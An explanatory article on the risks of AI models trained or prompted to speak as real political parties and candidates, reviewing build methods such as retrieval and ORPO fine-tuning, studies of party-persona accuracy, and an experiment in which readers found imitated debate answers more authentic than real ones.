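# Risks of AI models trained to speak as real political parties and candidates

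## How a model comes to speak for a party, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A persona-aligned model is a language model trained or instructed to answer as a real party, candidate or politician. Some politicians openly publish their own because it can answer more voters than they could meet. Researchers, supporters and opponents also build them, sometimes without asking the party or politician.

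Suppose a tenant opens a chatbot a month before an election and asks where the fictional Meadow Party stands on rents. The chatbot replies, "We will freeze rents for three years. Nobody should have to move house because a landlord wants a new kitchen." The tenant cannot tell from this whether anyone at the Meadow Party knows the chatbot exists, or whether the three-year figure comes from the party's manifesto or the model made it up.

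### Three ways to build the voice

The easiest method is to tell the model whom to imitate. The builder's software puts a hidden instruction, called the system prompt, before the tenant's question, and the model replies to the two together. The instruction can be short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, advises developers that even one sentence setting a role makes a difference. The prompt in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asks for a discussion partner who "holds the values and viewpoints typically associated with" a group, which the software fills in as Democrats or Republicans.

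A prompt doesn't change the model itself, so unless the builder pastes in the party's own texts, anything in the reply about the Meadow Party comes from the model's original training. That material may be old, thin for a small party, and partly written by the party's opponents. This method's weakness is that the reply reflects the party's reputation, or what is "typically associated" with it, which may or may not match its policy.

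Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model text to read before it answers. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the work into indexing, retrieval and generation. For the Meadow Party, indexing would mean cutting the manifesto into short passages and turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the tenant asks about rents, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its reply. The builder can show the passages beside the reply so that a suspicious voter can check the reply against them.

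The reply can still go wrong if the retrieved passages do not settle the question. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, distinguish between absent, vague and contradictory text. If the Meadow manifesto promised only to "act on rents", for example, a model that reported a three-year freeze would have retrieved the right passage but added details that are not in it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen set of texts. One such set, described in *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025), contains about 448,000 speeches from the UK Parliament, each labelled with the speaker's party, the topic, the section of the debate and the chamber. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the words of a speech from the words before them, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the real words more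 likely. The parameters then encode the party's vocabulary and habits of argument. As a result, the model can sound like the party on a question the party has never discussed, and readers have no source passage to check the reply against. The model also goes out of date when the party changes its position, unless somebody retrains it or gives it newer text to read.

Builders often mix the methods, for instance fine-tuning for tone, retrieval for facts and a prompt for house rules.

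A synthetic voice or face can be added to any of these. A voice-cloning tool learns the sound of a politician's voice from recordings and reads out any text it is given, and a video tool adds the face and moving lips. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a demonstration by Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, in which he and his digital double interviewed each other on video. The double's training material included many of his books. The words and the voice don't both have to come from AI. A forger can write a script by hand and clone only the voice, and a campaign can have a model write the words for the candidate to read. Realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video of a person are usually called deepfakes, whoever wrote the script, although legal definitions vary.

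### Four risks

Impersonation means presenting generated words, voice or images as those of a real person or party without their permission. For example, someone impersonates a mayor if they phone voters and use a clone of her voice to announce that she has left the race.

A misattributed position is a view that a system assigns to a party or candidate who does not hold it. Without anyone intending it, the Meadow chatbot might commit the party to abolishing tuition fees when the party has no policy on them.

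A synthetic campaign message is AI-generated text, audio or video that somebody uses to win or discourage votes. For example, a campaign might send two hundred thousand text messages signed by a candidate who hasn't read them. Such messages can be truthful. The risk comes from their volume, since a campaign can now send far more than its staff could check, and can word each one for its recipient so that no two voters see the same message.

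Finally, voters may mistake generated statements for official ones. The tenant goes to a public meeting, quotes the three-year freeze to a Meadow candidate and asks when it starts. The common remedy is to disclose that the audience is talking to an AI system or seeing generated content. This helps only partly, because a voter who knows that a machine wrote the reply still does not know whether the party endorses it.

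### Permission and accuracy

Arguments about these systems tend to conflate whether the party or politician authorised the system with whether its output matches their real position. An authorised AI version is a chatbot, voice or avatar that the politician has approved, but approval does not by itself make its replies correct. Authorised and unauthorised systems can both give correct or incorrect replies. Senator Ilse Brandt, who appears in the examples below, is fictional, as is the Meadow Party.

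| | The reply matches the real position | The reply does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Brandt puts a chatbot on her website. A voter asks about the coastal railway, and the reply gives Brandt's published view that the state should reopen it. | Another voter asks the same chatbot about fares. The reply promises free trains, which Brandt has never proposed. |
| **Not authorised** | A student builds an unofficial Meadow Party chatbot from the manifesto. Its reply on buses correctly gives the party's promise of free travel for under-18s. | A rival's volunteer circulates a "Meadow Party assistant" whose replies announce a new tax on family homes. |

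Brandt's chatbot appears in both columns of its row. One call to Brandt's office would settle whether it is authorised, because authorisation covers the whole system. Accuracy can differ from one reply to the next, so somebody has to check the answer to each question, and check it again whenever the policy changes.

The invented claim about free trains may well do more harm than one from a stranger would, because the voter found it on the senator's own site and had good reason to believe it. The student's chatbot is accurate, and if it is clearly labeled as unofficial, it does not impersonate the party. But the Meadow Party has no say in what the chatbot leaves out and cannot correct it if it makes a mistake.

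### Why a party is harder to imitate than a person

The table is based on the assumption that there is a real position to match. This is mostly safe for a single politician. A builder can ask Brandt and her chatbot the same hundred questions and count how many answers match. Brandt may dodge some of them or change her mind next year, but she is the only authority on her own position. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a digital double of a person can be tested this way, whereas a double of a party has to combine many people's views without losing their differences.

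The evidence for those views is spread across speeches, votes and policy documents, and all of it is imperfect. A vote in parliament can reflect party discipline, or what was on the agenda, more than what the member thinks.

Members of a party also disagree with each other. Lehmann (2026), in *Marching to different drums*, objects to the common practice in theories of party competition of treating a party as a single actor. The paper opens with the German Christian Democratic Union in January 2025, when its leader, Friedrich Merz, brought a motion to restrict immigration severely and passed it with the votes of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland. Angela Merkel, the former chancellor and party leader, publicly criticised him, and regional leaders of the party announced that they would stop the measure in the other chamber. A chatbot answering as the party that week could reasonably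 have given Merz's position, since he led the party. But a voter who asked whether the party supported him would have needed to hear about the disagreement.

Lehmann also argues that parties tend to avoid the issues that divide them, or to blur their positions on them. This matters for retrieval. The line about rents in the Meadow manifesto may be vague on purpose, because the party's councillors want a freeze and its members of parliament do not. If so, a model that gives a definite answer makes a promise the party deliberately avoided.

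A group can hold an official view that none of its members holds. The philosopher Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives the example of a chess club deciding whether to meet in the library on Fridays. The club will do so if the library is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate, and it votes on each condition separately. Each third of the members rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition passes by two to one. The club officially accepts that all three conditions hold, although every member thinks one of them fails. A model trained on what the members say would learn three different reasons to answer no, while a model that reads the minutes would answer yes. A party conference that votes clause by clause can produce the same mismatch.

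People who compare parties professionally have had to decide which sources take priority. Vote Compass is a voting advice application, an online tool that compares a voter's views with the stated positions of parties or candidates. Vox Pop Labs' *Vote Compass Methodology* (2025) ranks election platforms first, then official policy documents, then statements by candidates and party press releases. Next are statements by ministers or party spokespeople on the subject, then those by other elected representatives, and finally the party's constitution and resolutions passed by its members. The parties also place themselves on each question. A party that disagrees with the researchers' placement must support its own with public statements, and a board of scholars rules on any remaining disputes.

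This convention is workable, but others are defensible. Members who think the conference decides policy would be unlikely to rank their own resolutions last. The builder of a party chatbot makes the same choice when deciding which documents to index or train on, usually without publishing a ranking or having a board to hear complaints.

### What makes a statement official

An official statement is one that someone with authority made or approved, and that the public can hold that person or party to. It does not have to be correct. The student's summary of the bus policy is unofficial even though it is accurate, but if a press officer misstates the policy, that statement is official and the party has to correct it.

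Ludwig explains how one person's words can commit another. The politician, or the party by its own procedures, appoints a spokesperson, and the audience understands the arrangement and knows who holds the job. The spokesperson's words then commit the politician much as the politician's own words would, even if the spokesperson does not believe them. If the politician knows the words are false, the politician is lying. A clone of a mayor's voice does not commit the mayor to anything, even if listeners believe the mayor is speaking, because nobody appointed the person behind it.

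It is harder to say whose speech an authorised chatbot produces. Ludwig distinguishes a spokesperson who reads out a prepared text from one who answers questions in her own words under general instructions. The prepared text is plainly the politician's, but the politician cannot have intended each sentence of the free answers, and reporters usually attribute those to the spokesperson. A chatbot that plays back answers approved in advance resembles the spokesperson reading a prepared text. One that composes its replies is closer to the spokesperson answering freely, except that a human spokesperson can explain herself, take a remark back or lose her job over it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies therefore leaves a gap in responsibility for what they say. The paper suggests that responsibility fits the chatbot itself best, but concedes that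 this means either chatbots are not really speaking or the notion of responsibility has to widen.

Neither option is much use to a voter, who needs a person to complain to. The obvious person is whoever released the chatbot under their own name, but a politician can approve a chatbot without approving everything it says. Brandt, for example, might say on her website that only her signed press releases bind her. Her chatbot would still be authorised, but its replies would no longer be official, and the voter could not hold her to the promise of free trains.

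## A Swiss model trained on candidates' own comments

Swiss voters can fill in a questionnaire on the voting advice application smartvote, which ranks candidates for them. About 85% of candidates have a profile there, and one voter in five consults it before an election. Candidates can add a comment to each answer to explain their position. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on about 100,000 of these comments, from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023, to answer as a member of whichever Swiss party the prompt names. The researchers worked as academics and not for any party, so the model is unauthorised, although they documented it openly.

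The team first had ChatGPT fill in the 30-question version of the 2023 survey, and seven of the twelve candidates who matched it best belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth party. This lean matters more because the model did not reliably drop it on request. When the researchers told ChatGPT to answer as each of four parties on whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, it answered yes for all four and mentioned tuition vouchers for poorer families in nearly the same words each time. The researchers judged its answer for one of them, the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), to have little in common with the party's real stance.

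### Two comments for every prompt

The training prompt describes the model as a Swiss policy advisor who belongs to a given party and replies in a given language, and it ends with a request for its opinion on a given issue. About three quarters of the comments are in German, most of the rest are in French, and about 2% are in Italian.

The software pairs each prompt with two real comments on the same issue and in the same language. The preferred answer comes from a candidate of the party named in the prompt, and the rejected answer from a candidate of another party. For example, if the prompt names the SVP, German and school opportunities, the preferred answer might come from an SVP candidate in Zurich and the rejected one from a Social Democrat in Bern. Since the issue and the language are the same, the model has to learn what distinguishes the parties.

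This pairing treats candidates from different parties as if they disagree, though they often don't. On a question where the SVP and the Social Democrats agree, the rejected comment may state exactly what the SVP believes, yet training still makes the model less likely to produce it. A comment from a candidate who disagrees with their own party also counts as a preferred answer for that party. With about 93,000 training comments, such cases may have little effect on questions that clearly divide the parties. But where the parties hold similar positions, the method can reward differences in wording that don't reflect any difference in policy.

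The researchers kept 14 issues from the 2023 survey out of the training data, seven for development and seven for the final test. The model therefore had to answer questions about issues it had not been trained on, as it would if a voter asked about this month's news.

### The loss function

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Stammbach and colleagues used a loss from Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* (2024), which stands for odds ratio preference optimization. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model only to make the preferred answers more likely. When Hong and colleagues trained a small model that way, the rejected answers also became more likely, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. In the Swiss case, a model fine-tuned that way on SVP comments about schools also learns how Swiss candidates of any party write about schools, which makes the Social Democrat's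 comment more likely too.

ORPO adds a penalty for this:

total loss = supervised loss + λ × odds-ratio loss

The supervised loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ is a weight that the builder chooses. To calculate the second part, the software first finds how probable the model makes each comment. A model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, given the prompt and the text so far. The software averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so that a long comment doesn't count as improbable just because it is long, and converts the result back into a single probability, P. The odds of the comment are P / (1 − P). The odds ratio, OR, is the odds of the preferred comment divided by the odds of the rejected one. Then:

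odds-ratio loss = −log σ(log OR)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and here it works out to OR / (1 + OR).

Suppose the average token probability is 0.6 for the right party's comment and 0.4 for the other party's. The odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25 and the loss is −log(2.25 / 3.25), or about 0.37. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the odds become 4 and 0.25, the odds ratio rises to 16, and the loss falls to about 0.06. The table also includes a case where the model starts out favouring the other party's comment. The table's last column uses a weight λ of 0.1. Hong and colleagues report weights from 0.1 to 0.25 for their three larger models.

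| Right party's comment | Other party's comment | Odds ratio | Odds-ratio loss | Supervised loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The weight is so small that most of the total comes from the supervised part, and the comparison between parties acts as a correction. This correction shrinks as the model improves, because one of its factors, 1 / (1 + OR), falls from 0.69 in the first row to 0.06 in the last.

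The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct party's wording than to another party's. The calculation does not account for whether a comment is true or states the party's policy.

### What the tests measured

Stammbach and colleagues applied this method to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and compared it with ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 without special training. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to today's chatbots.

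The first test measured how much the answers for different parties overlapped, by dividing the number of words two answers share by the number of words that appear in either. The ORPO model averaged 0.24, roughly half the figure for ChatGPT 3.5. The second test used MAUVE, an automatic score that is higher the more closely a body of generated text resembles a body of human text. "Few-shot" in the table means that the prompt included example comments.

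| Model | MAUVE score, development and test issues together |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, few-shot | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

ORPO performed best by a wide margin. But ChatGPT with examples in the prompt beat Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning, so even in 2024 a developer with no training budget could achieve much of the same result.

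Neither score measures whether a stance is accurate. A model that assigned positions to the parties at random would produce answers with little overlap. A generated comment can also match an SVP candidate's in length, vocabulary and tone but take the wrong position, since "we support" and "we oppose" differ by a word.

In the human evaluation, a Swiss annotator with a degree in political science read pairs of answers from different models, along with real comments, and chose the answer that better reflected the comments and the party's stance. The annotator preferred the ORPO model's answers in around 60% of cases. The researchers also sorted 68 of the decisions involving that model by the reason for the choice. In 35 of them the losing answer was inaccurate, and the ORPO model won 60% of these, so its own answer was the inaccurate one in about 14. In another 27 the losing answer was less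 nuanced, and the ORPO model won only 44% of these.

All this rests on one annotator's judgement. To check it, the researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 items at length and agreed on their own verdicts. The annotator's agreement with these verdicts was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 without the ties and fell to 0.34 on items where the annotator knew little about the party's position. The low agreement on unfamiliar positions is a concern for public use, because voters who ask a party chatbot a question usually don't know the answer either.

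A preference for one of two answers also does not show that the better one is correct. A direct check was possible because smartvote candidates choose an answer to each question as well as commenting on it. Each generated comment could have been classified as for or against and compared with the answer most of the party's candidates chose. The paper's four sets of results do not include this comparison.

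### Models trained on speeches

In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) compared a model with positions on record. They trained separate versions of Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the speeches of five party groups in the European Parliament. They then gave each version the 22 statements of EUandI, a voting advice questionnaire from the 2019 European election. Each version had to pick one of five options, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and justify its choice. The choice and the justification often contradicted each other. A version might agree completely with a statement and then argue against it, so Chalkidis and Brandl had to read the justifications and code them by hand. The same model could therefore have given opposite positions to a voter who wanted a yes or no and one who wanted reasons.

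The versions for the Greens and for the far-right Identity and Democracy group matched the recorded positions well. The version for the Left group matched on its justifications but not on its choices. The version for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) matched worst, even though EPP members gave 29% of the roughly 87,000 speeches, more than any other group. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect the cause is the party's breadth, as its members disagree with each other more than the Greens do. When the two researchers coded German parties' positions themselves, they also did worse on the broader party, agreeing with the official answers 90% of the time for the Greens and 75% for the Christian Democrats, the EPP member that later quarrelled in public over Merz's immigration motion.

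One way to represent a broad party is to model its members first. Gudiño-Rosero gives each Swiss lawmaker an agent, a language model connected to that person's votes and speeches, and ties the agent's position to the vote the lawmaker cast. Another model drafts a statement for the party, and the agents list what the draft omits or distorts, over five rounds of drafting. A faction counts as represented if its agents give the statement an average of at least 3.75 out of 5, and a small faction counts as much as a large one. This method preserves disagreement within the party, which training on a collection of speeches does not. But the agents rate the statement themselves, and no lawmaker has to approve it.

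In ParliaBench, Koniaris and colleagues tested party models on wording alone. They fine-tuned five models on speeches from the UK Parliament and compared them with the untrained versions, using 27,560 generated speeches. Software converted each speech to numbers and measured how close it was to the average of the named party's real speeches. Four of the five models improved with training. One trained model scored 0.436 when speaking as non-affiliated members, and another scored 0.664 when speaking as the bishops in the House of Lords, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in overall difficulty between parties.

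A speech can score well on ParliaBench by covering the party's usual subjects in its usual phrases, regardless of the position it takes. Koniaris and colleagues did not validate the scores with human readers or check the speeches for factual accuracy. ParliaBench is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning makes a model sound more like a party, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model attributes positions to the party that it doesn't hold.

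### How well newer models know the parties

The broadest recent test, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), asked 39 models whether German parties had answered agree, disagree or neither to the statements in Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application. It covers 4,788 positions taken by 64 parties over the last four federal elections. The two best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, were right 67.1% of the time. The median for small European models was 31.2%, about what random guessing would achieve. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may well do better, but many of the 39 are free to download and are the kind a student or a small campaign would adapt.

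Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found that AI models were better at comparing parties' emphasis on an issue than at rating a single party's. They asked seven commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how much Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasized various issues in their manifestos, but not whether the parties were for or against anything. The models were right 58.1% of the time when asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, while always giving the same answer would have scored at most 22.2%. When asked to place a single party on a four-step scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, below the 37.9% they would have scored by always choosing the lowest step.

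Attia and Chudziak suggest this happens because people compare how much parties care about welfare far more often than they write how much any one party cares. A party chatbot mostly gets the harder kind of question, since voters ask it about one party. When the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties into the prompt, accuracy in placing a party rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. Manifestos rarely state the answer so plainly, so a chatbot that retrieves passages from one may not show the same gain.

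### Which parties fit worst

Much of the evidence on this comes from the European Parliament, where researchers can compare predictions with recorded votes. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave models a politician's name, party, country and a few other details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate, and asked how that person would vote. They covered 710 politicians and 47 votes from 2024. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real votes it correctly identifies. A rule that always predicts a vote in favour scored 0.666.

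| Group | Best model | Always "in favour" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.711 | 0.521 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.768 |
| Social Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.529 | 0.135 |

The model scored best for the centre and centre-left and worst for the far right. As the right-hand column shows, the rule does about as well as the model for Social Democrats and liberals, because they voted in favour so often. The model improves on the rule most for Identity and Democracy, where its score is lowest, because that group often opposed or abstained. A low score can therefore mean that a party's votes are hard to predict or that the model represents the party badly.

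In a second experiment, which avoids part of this problem, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the debate speeches with generated ones that argued the opposite. Simulated politicians from the centre and centre-left mostly kept their votes, while those from the far left and far right changed theirs much more often. The speeches seem to have influenced the simulated radicals' votes as much as their supposed convictions did, although the researchers caution that differences in style, such as length, could also have had an effect. If a chatbot behaved the same way, a voter could argue a far-right or far-left persona out of its party's position more easily than a Social Democratic one.

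*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) examines the probabilities that models give to parties' real texts. It ranks party families in ten languages by how predictable their manifestos are, with a score of 4 for a family that always comes first and 0 for one that always comes last. For the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, social democrats scored 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In Portugal, the manifesto texts of the far-right party Chega were the least predictable of nine parties' for all ten models. Instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern, which suggests that the gap comes from the original training data and that a better prompt will not remove it. A model is less likely to write as a party does if it gives the party's real texts a low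 probability, but it may still state the party's positions correctly.

Not every study finds that models do worst on the far right. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used European Parliament votes, models predicted centrist and liberal groups best but did better on the far right than on the far left and the Greens. The paper's explanation is that far-right speeches may be more uniform and direct. Chalkidis and Brandl's trained models also reproduced the far right better than the centre-right.

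Two different difficulties may explain why these results differ. A model with only a prompt depends on how well its original training covered the party, which favours the large mainstream groups. Fine-tuning supplies the missing text, and after that a party's internal disagreements may matter more. This is a conjecture, because the studies used different models and tasks. A builder has to test every party separately, because a model with a good average score can still get one party wrong most of the time.

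### Do the reasons for building it survive release?

Stammbach and colleagues wanted to counter ChatGPT's political lean and give people an accurate account of every party. That lean now seems harder to attribute to one party. Before the 2026 Swedish election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the default positions of six models with those of eight parties on 97 propositions. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically distinguishable. Even the closest distances averaged about 1.5 points on a scale four points wide, so the models' defaults did not closely match any party's programme.

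The second reason is stronger. The researchers proposed software that would prompt the trained model for each party's answer and then have GPT-4o summarise the answers in a balanced overview. They tested this on the education question. The overview based on ChatGPT's answers wrongly described a broad consensus in favour of vouchers. The overview based on the trained model's answers described a real disagreement, in which some parties wanted the state to do more, others left schools to the cantons and others thought existing opportunities were sufficient. Voters already ask general chatbots about parties, so this is a fair argument for offering them something better.

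But the better overview doesn't name the parties, so readers cannot check who holds which view, and a party cannot see whether the model got its position wrong. A simpler system would avoid this problem by retrieving the relevant candiddoes' comments, which Smartvote users can already look up, and quoting them with names attached. It could not answer on issues that no candidate has discussed, but those are the issues where a model is most likely to invent an answer.

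The training data also limits what providers of a public version could promise. The comments end in 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that parties may have changed their positions since. They also express the views of individual candidates, which Vote Compass ranks below a party's platform and policy documents. Stammbach and colleagues say that their model still produces made-up claims and that they do not advocate commercial use. They want any company that does offer a model with a political leaning to be open about it or let users control it.

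The overview requires only the summary, but the same model can write any number of separate comments in the voice of an SVP or Social Democratic candidate. The paper counts the higher MAUVE score as a success, but a forger would want it too. Kreutner and colleagues saw the danger in their own simulations, where some of the generated reasoning drew on true details of a politician's life and sounded plausible, but defended a position the politician had not taken in the vote. The means to produce such text are already public, though whether audiences would believe it is a separate question.

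Stammbach and colleagues published their code and data, so others can rebuild the model. Chalkidis and Brandl released their European party models under a licence that allows only non-commercial research. Koniaris and colleagues released their British models under a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse, even commercial, with credit. In their ethics statement, they say users must identify the speeches as AI-generated and must not pass them off as those of real parliamentarians, but the licence does not require this. A campaign that used the European models to write fake comments from a rival's supporters would break the licence. If it used the British models and credited the source, it would go against the ethics statement but not the copyright licence.

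## A British test of imitated debate answers

A generated speech can resemble a party's real speeches on every automatic measure without convincing people. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) showed 948 British adults debate answers that ChatGPT had written in the names of real panellists. The participants rated these as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) republished the experiment in a journal, as *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, and added a check of the positions that the imitations took.

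### How the experiment worked

Question Time is a BBC television programme on which a panel answers questions from the audience. The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from thirty episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. Half of the panellists were politicians, and the rest were mostly business people, journalists, medical experts and writers.

For each real answer, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote another answer to the same question in the same person's name. The prompt contained the question, the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia page, and an instruction to reply conversationally in about 200 words. The researchers did not fine-tune the model or give it any speeches or manifestos, so a forger could easily put in more effort than they did.

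They recruited the participants in June 2024, shortly before a general election, and told them only that the questions and answers came from the programme. They then divided them at random into three groups:

- **One answer alone.** Participants read a question, a speaker's name and one answer, either real or imitated. They rated its authenticity, its coherence (how logically it flowed) and its relevance (how well it addressed the question).
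- **Side by side.** Participants read both answers together and compared them on the same three qualities. They also rated how similar the two were in content.
- **With a biography.** Participants read one answer along with the Wikipedia paragraph about the speaker, and rated whether the answer came from that person. As a control, some of the real answers carried the name and biography of a different panellist, chosen at random.

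The control was there to show whether people would believe anything that sounded like a television debate.

### How large the differences were

The 2024 version gives the differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages against the spread of the ratings:

d = (average rating of imitations − average rating of real answers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings lie from their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.66 means that the average imitation scores higher than about 75% of the real answers, compared with 50% for a d of 0. In the side-by-side condition, d is the average preference for the imitation divided by the spread of the preferences.

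| Condition | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer alone | 0.66 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Side by side | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| With a biography | 0.28 | not rated | not rated |

The 2026 version replaces d with a measure based on the order of the ratings, which suits a five-point scale better. The pattern is the same, with a large effect on authenticity for answers shown alone and a weak one in the other two conditions.

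The lower figures are probably the better guide to impersonation. Participants who saw one answer alone had to agree or disagree that "the response to the question is authentic", which some may have taken to mean that it sounded sincere. In the biography condition, the statement was that the response "came from the speaker described above", which is much harder to misread, and d was 0.28. The biography itself may also have contributed to the drop. An imitation can deceive people even with a d of zero, because they would then believe it as readily as the real thing.

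The control showed that participants did not believe everything. They rated real answers under the wrong name lower than real answers under the right name (d = 0.46) and lower than imitations (d = 0.71). However, a random swap can produce a crude mismatch, such as a novelist's words under a minister's name. Participants also judged the imitations against the same paragraph the model had used to write them, so a reasonable fit was almost guaranteed. The control therefore provides little evidence about whether people would notice a false position that suited the politician's party and career.

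Participants who were familiar with the speaker gave much the same pattern of ratings as everyone else, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

### When the imitation said something else

Participants who saw both answers judged that about half of the pairs differed in content and about a third were similar. Similarity had almost no relation to how authentic the imitation seemed (correlation −0.16, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one).

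The finding that people accepted answers with different content matters more for misattributed positions than the authenticity scores do. An imitation that matches the real answer misleads people only about who wrote it, but one with different content can also mislead them about the politician's views. In a statement from the University of Passau, Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, called this finding "particularly problematic" because somebody could use such answers to misinform the public about what the speaker thinks.

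Two answers with different content can still take the same position, by making different arguments for the same policy. For the 2026 version, the researchers read 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged different.

| What the two answers did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both addressed the question and took the same position | 16 |
| Both addressed the question, which did not call for a position | 5 |
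| Both addressed the question and took different positions | 13 |
| Only the imitation addressed the question | 14 |
| Only the panellist addressed the question | 2 |

From the 13 conflicting pairs, Herbold and colleagues estimate that about 13% of all the imitations took a different position from the real speaker. With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 8% to 19%. The estimate could be too low because it assumes no conflicts among the pairs that participants had not judged to be different. It could also be too high, because the researchers compared each imitation with what the panellist said on one evening, and some of the 13 may match a view that the person has expressed elsewhere.

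The 14 pairs in which the panellist dodged the question but the imitation answered it are harder to classify. Voters might welcome such answers, which are part of the case for political chatbots. But if the panellist dodged on purpose, the model has made a commitment that the panellist avoided. The Meadow chatbot would do the same if it turned a deliberately vague line on rents into a firm promise. If all 14 count as misattributed positions, the share rises from 13% to about a quarter.

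The researchers did not tell the model which position to take, so these conflicts were accidental. A forger would choose the position, and the experiment did not test whether people would still believe the answers.

### Live speech against written text

The panellists spoke without a script in front of television cameras, while the model wrote its answers and was told to answer only the question. Herbold conceded in an interview for 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the setting was "a bit unfair" to the speakers, and said the team had expected the imitations to be more coherent. The authenticity ratings surprised him more. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, suggests the imitations may have seemed more authentic simply because they read like an edited press release.

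The wording of the answers supports this concern. The imitations repeated far more of the question's own words (d = 1.81) and used a more varied vocabulary (d = 1.67). They rarely included phrases such as "I think", which the panellists used often. The researchers ruled out length and spelling mistakes as explanations for the ratings, but they could not separate the quality of the imitation from the difference between speech and writing. A fairer test would compare imitated press releases with real ones.

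Participants also often disagreed with each other. At least two people rated each answer, and their agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was never higher than 0.55. With two raters, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between them. Averages over 520 pairs of answers can still be reliable when individual ratings are noisy, so this doesn't undermine the main comparison. But it weakens the finding about content, because noise in both ratings would partly hide any real relation between similarity and authenticity.

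Finally, participants rated text in a survey rather than choosing how to vote. They had no reason to suspect a forgery, whereas someone who sees a surprising quotation during a campaign can look it up or ask the party. The experiment is good evidence of what an unsuspecting reader will believe, but it did not measure how well a suspicious reader can spot a fake or whether believing one changes a vote.

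### What a detector can and cannot settle

In preliminary work, Herbold and colleagues also ran an existing AI-text detector on the answers, and it distinguished real answers from imitated ones with 89% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of its flags would be wrong if generated quotations were rare. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 quotations, of which 20 are generated, and the detector is right 89% of the time on both kinds. It will catch about 18 of the generated quotations and wrongly flag about 108 real ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. The researchers warn that more sophisticated forgeries may fool such a detector. Differences between speech and writing may also have helped it, and these would disappear if the real statements were written too.

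Detection is also weaker on short texts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses Pangram, a commercial detector that works best on texts of more than 100 words written in complete sentences. Many political quotations on social media are shorter than that.

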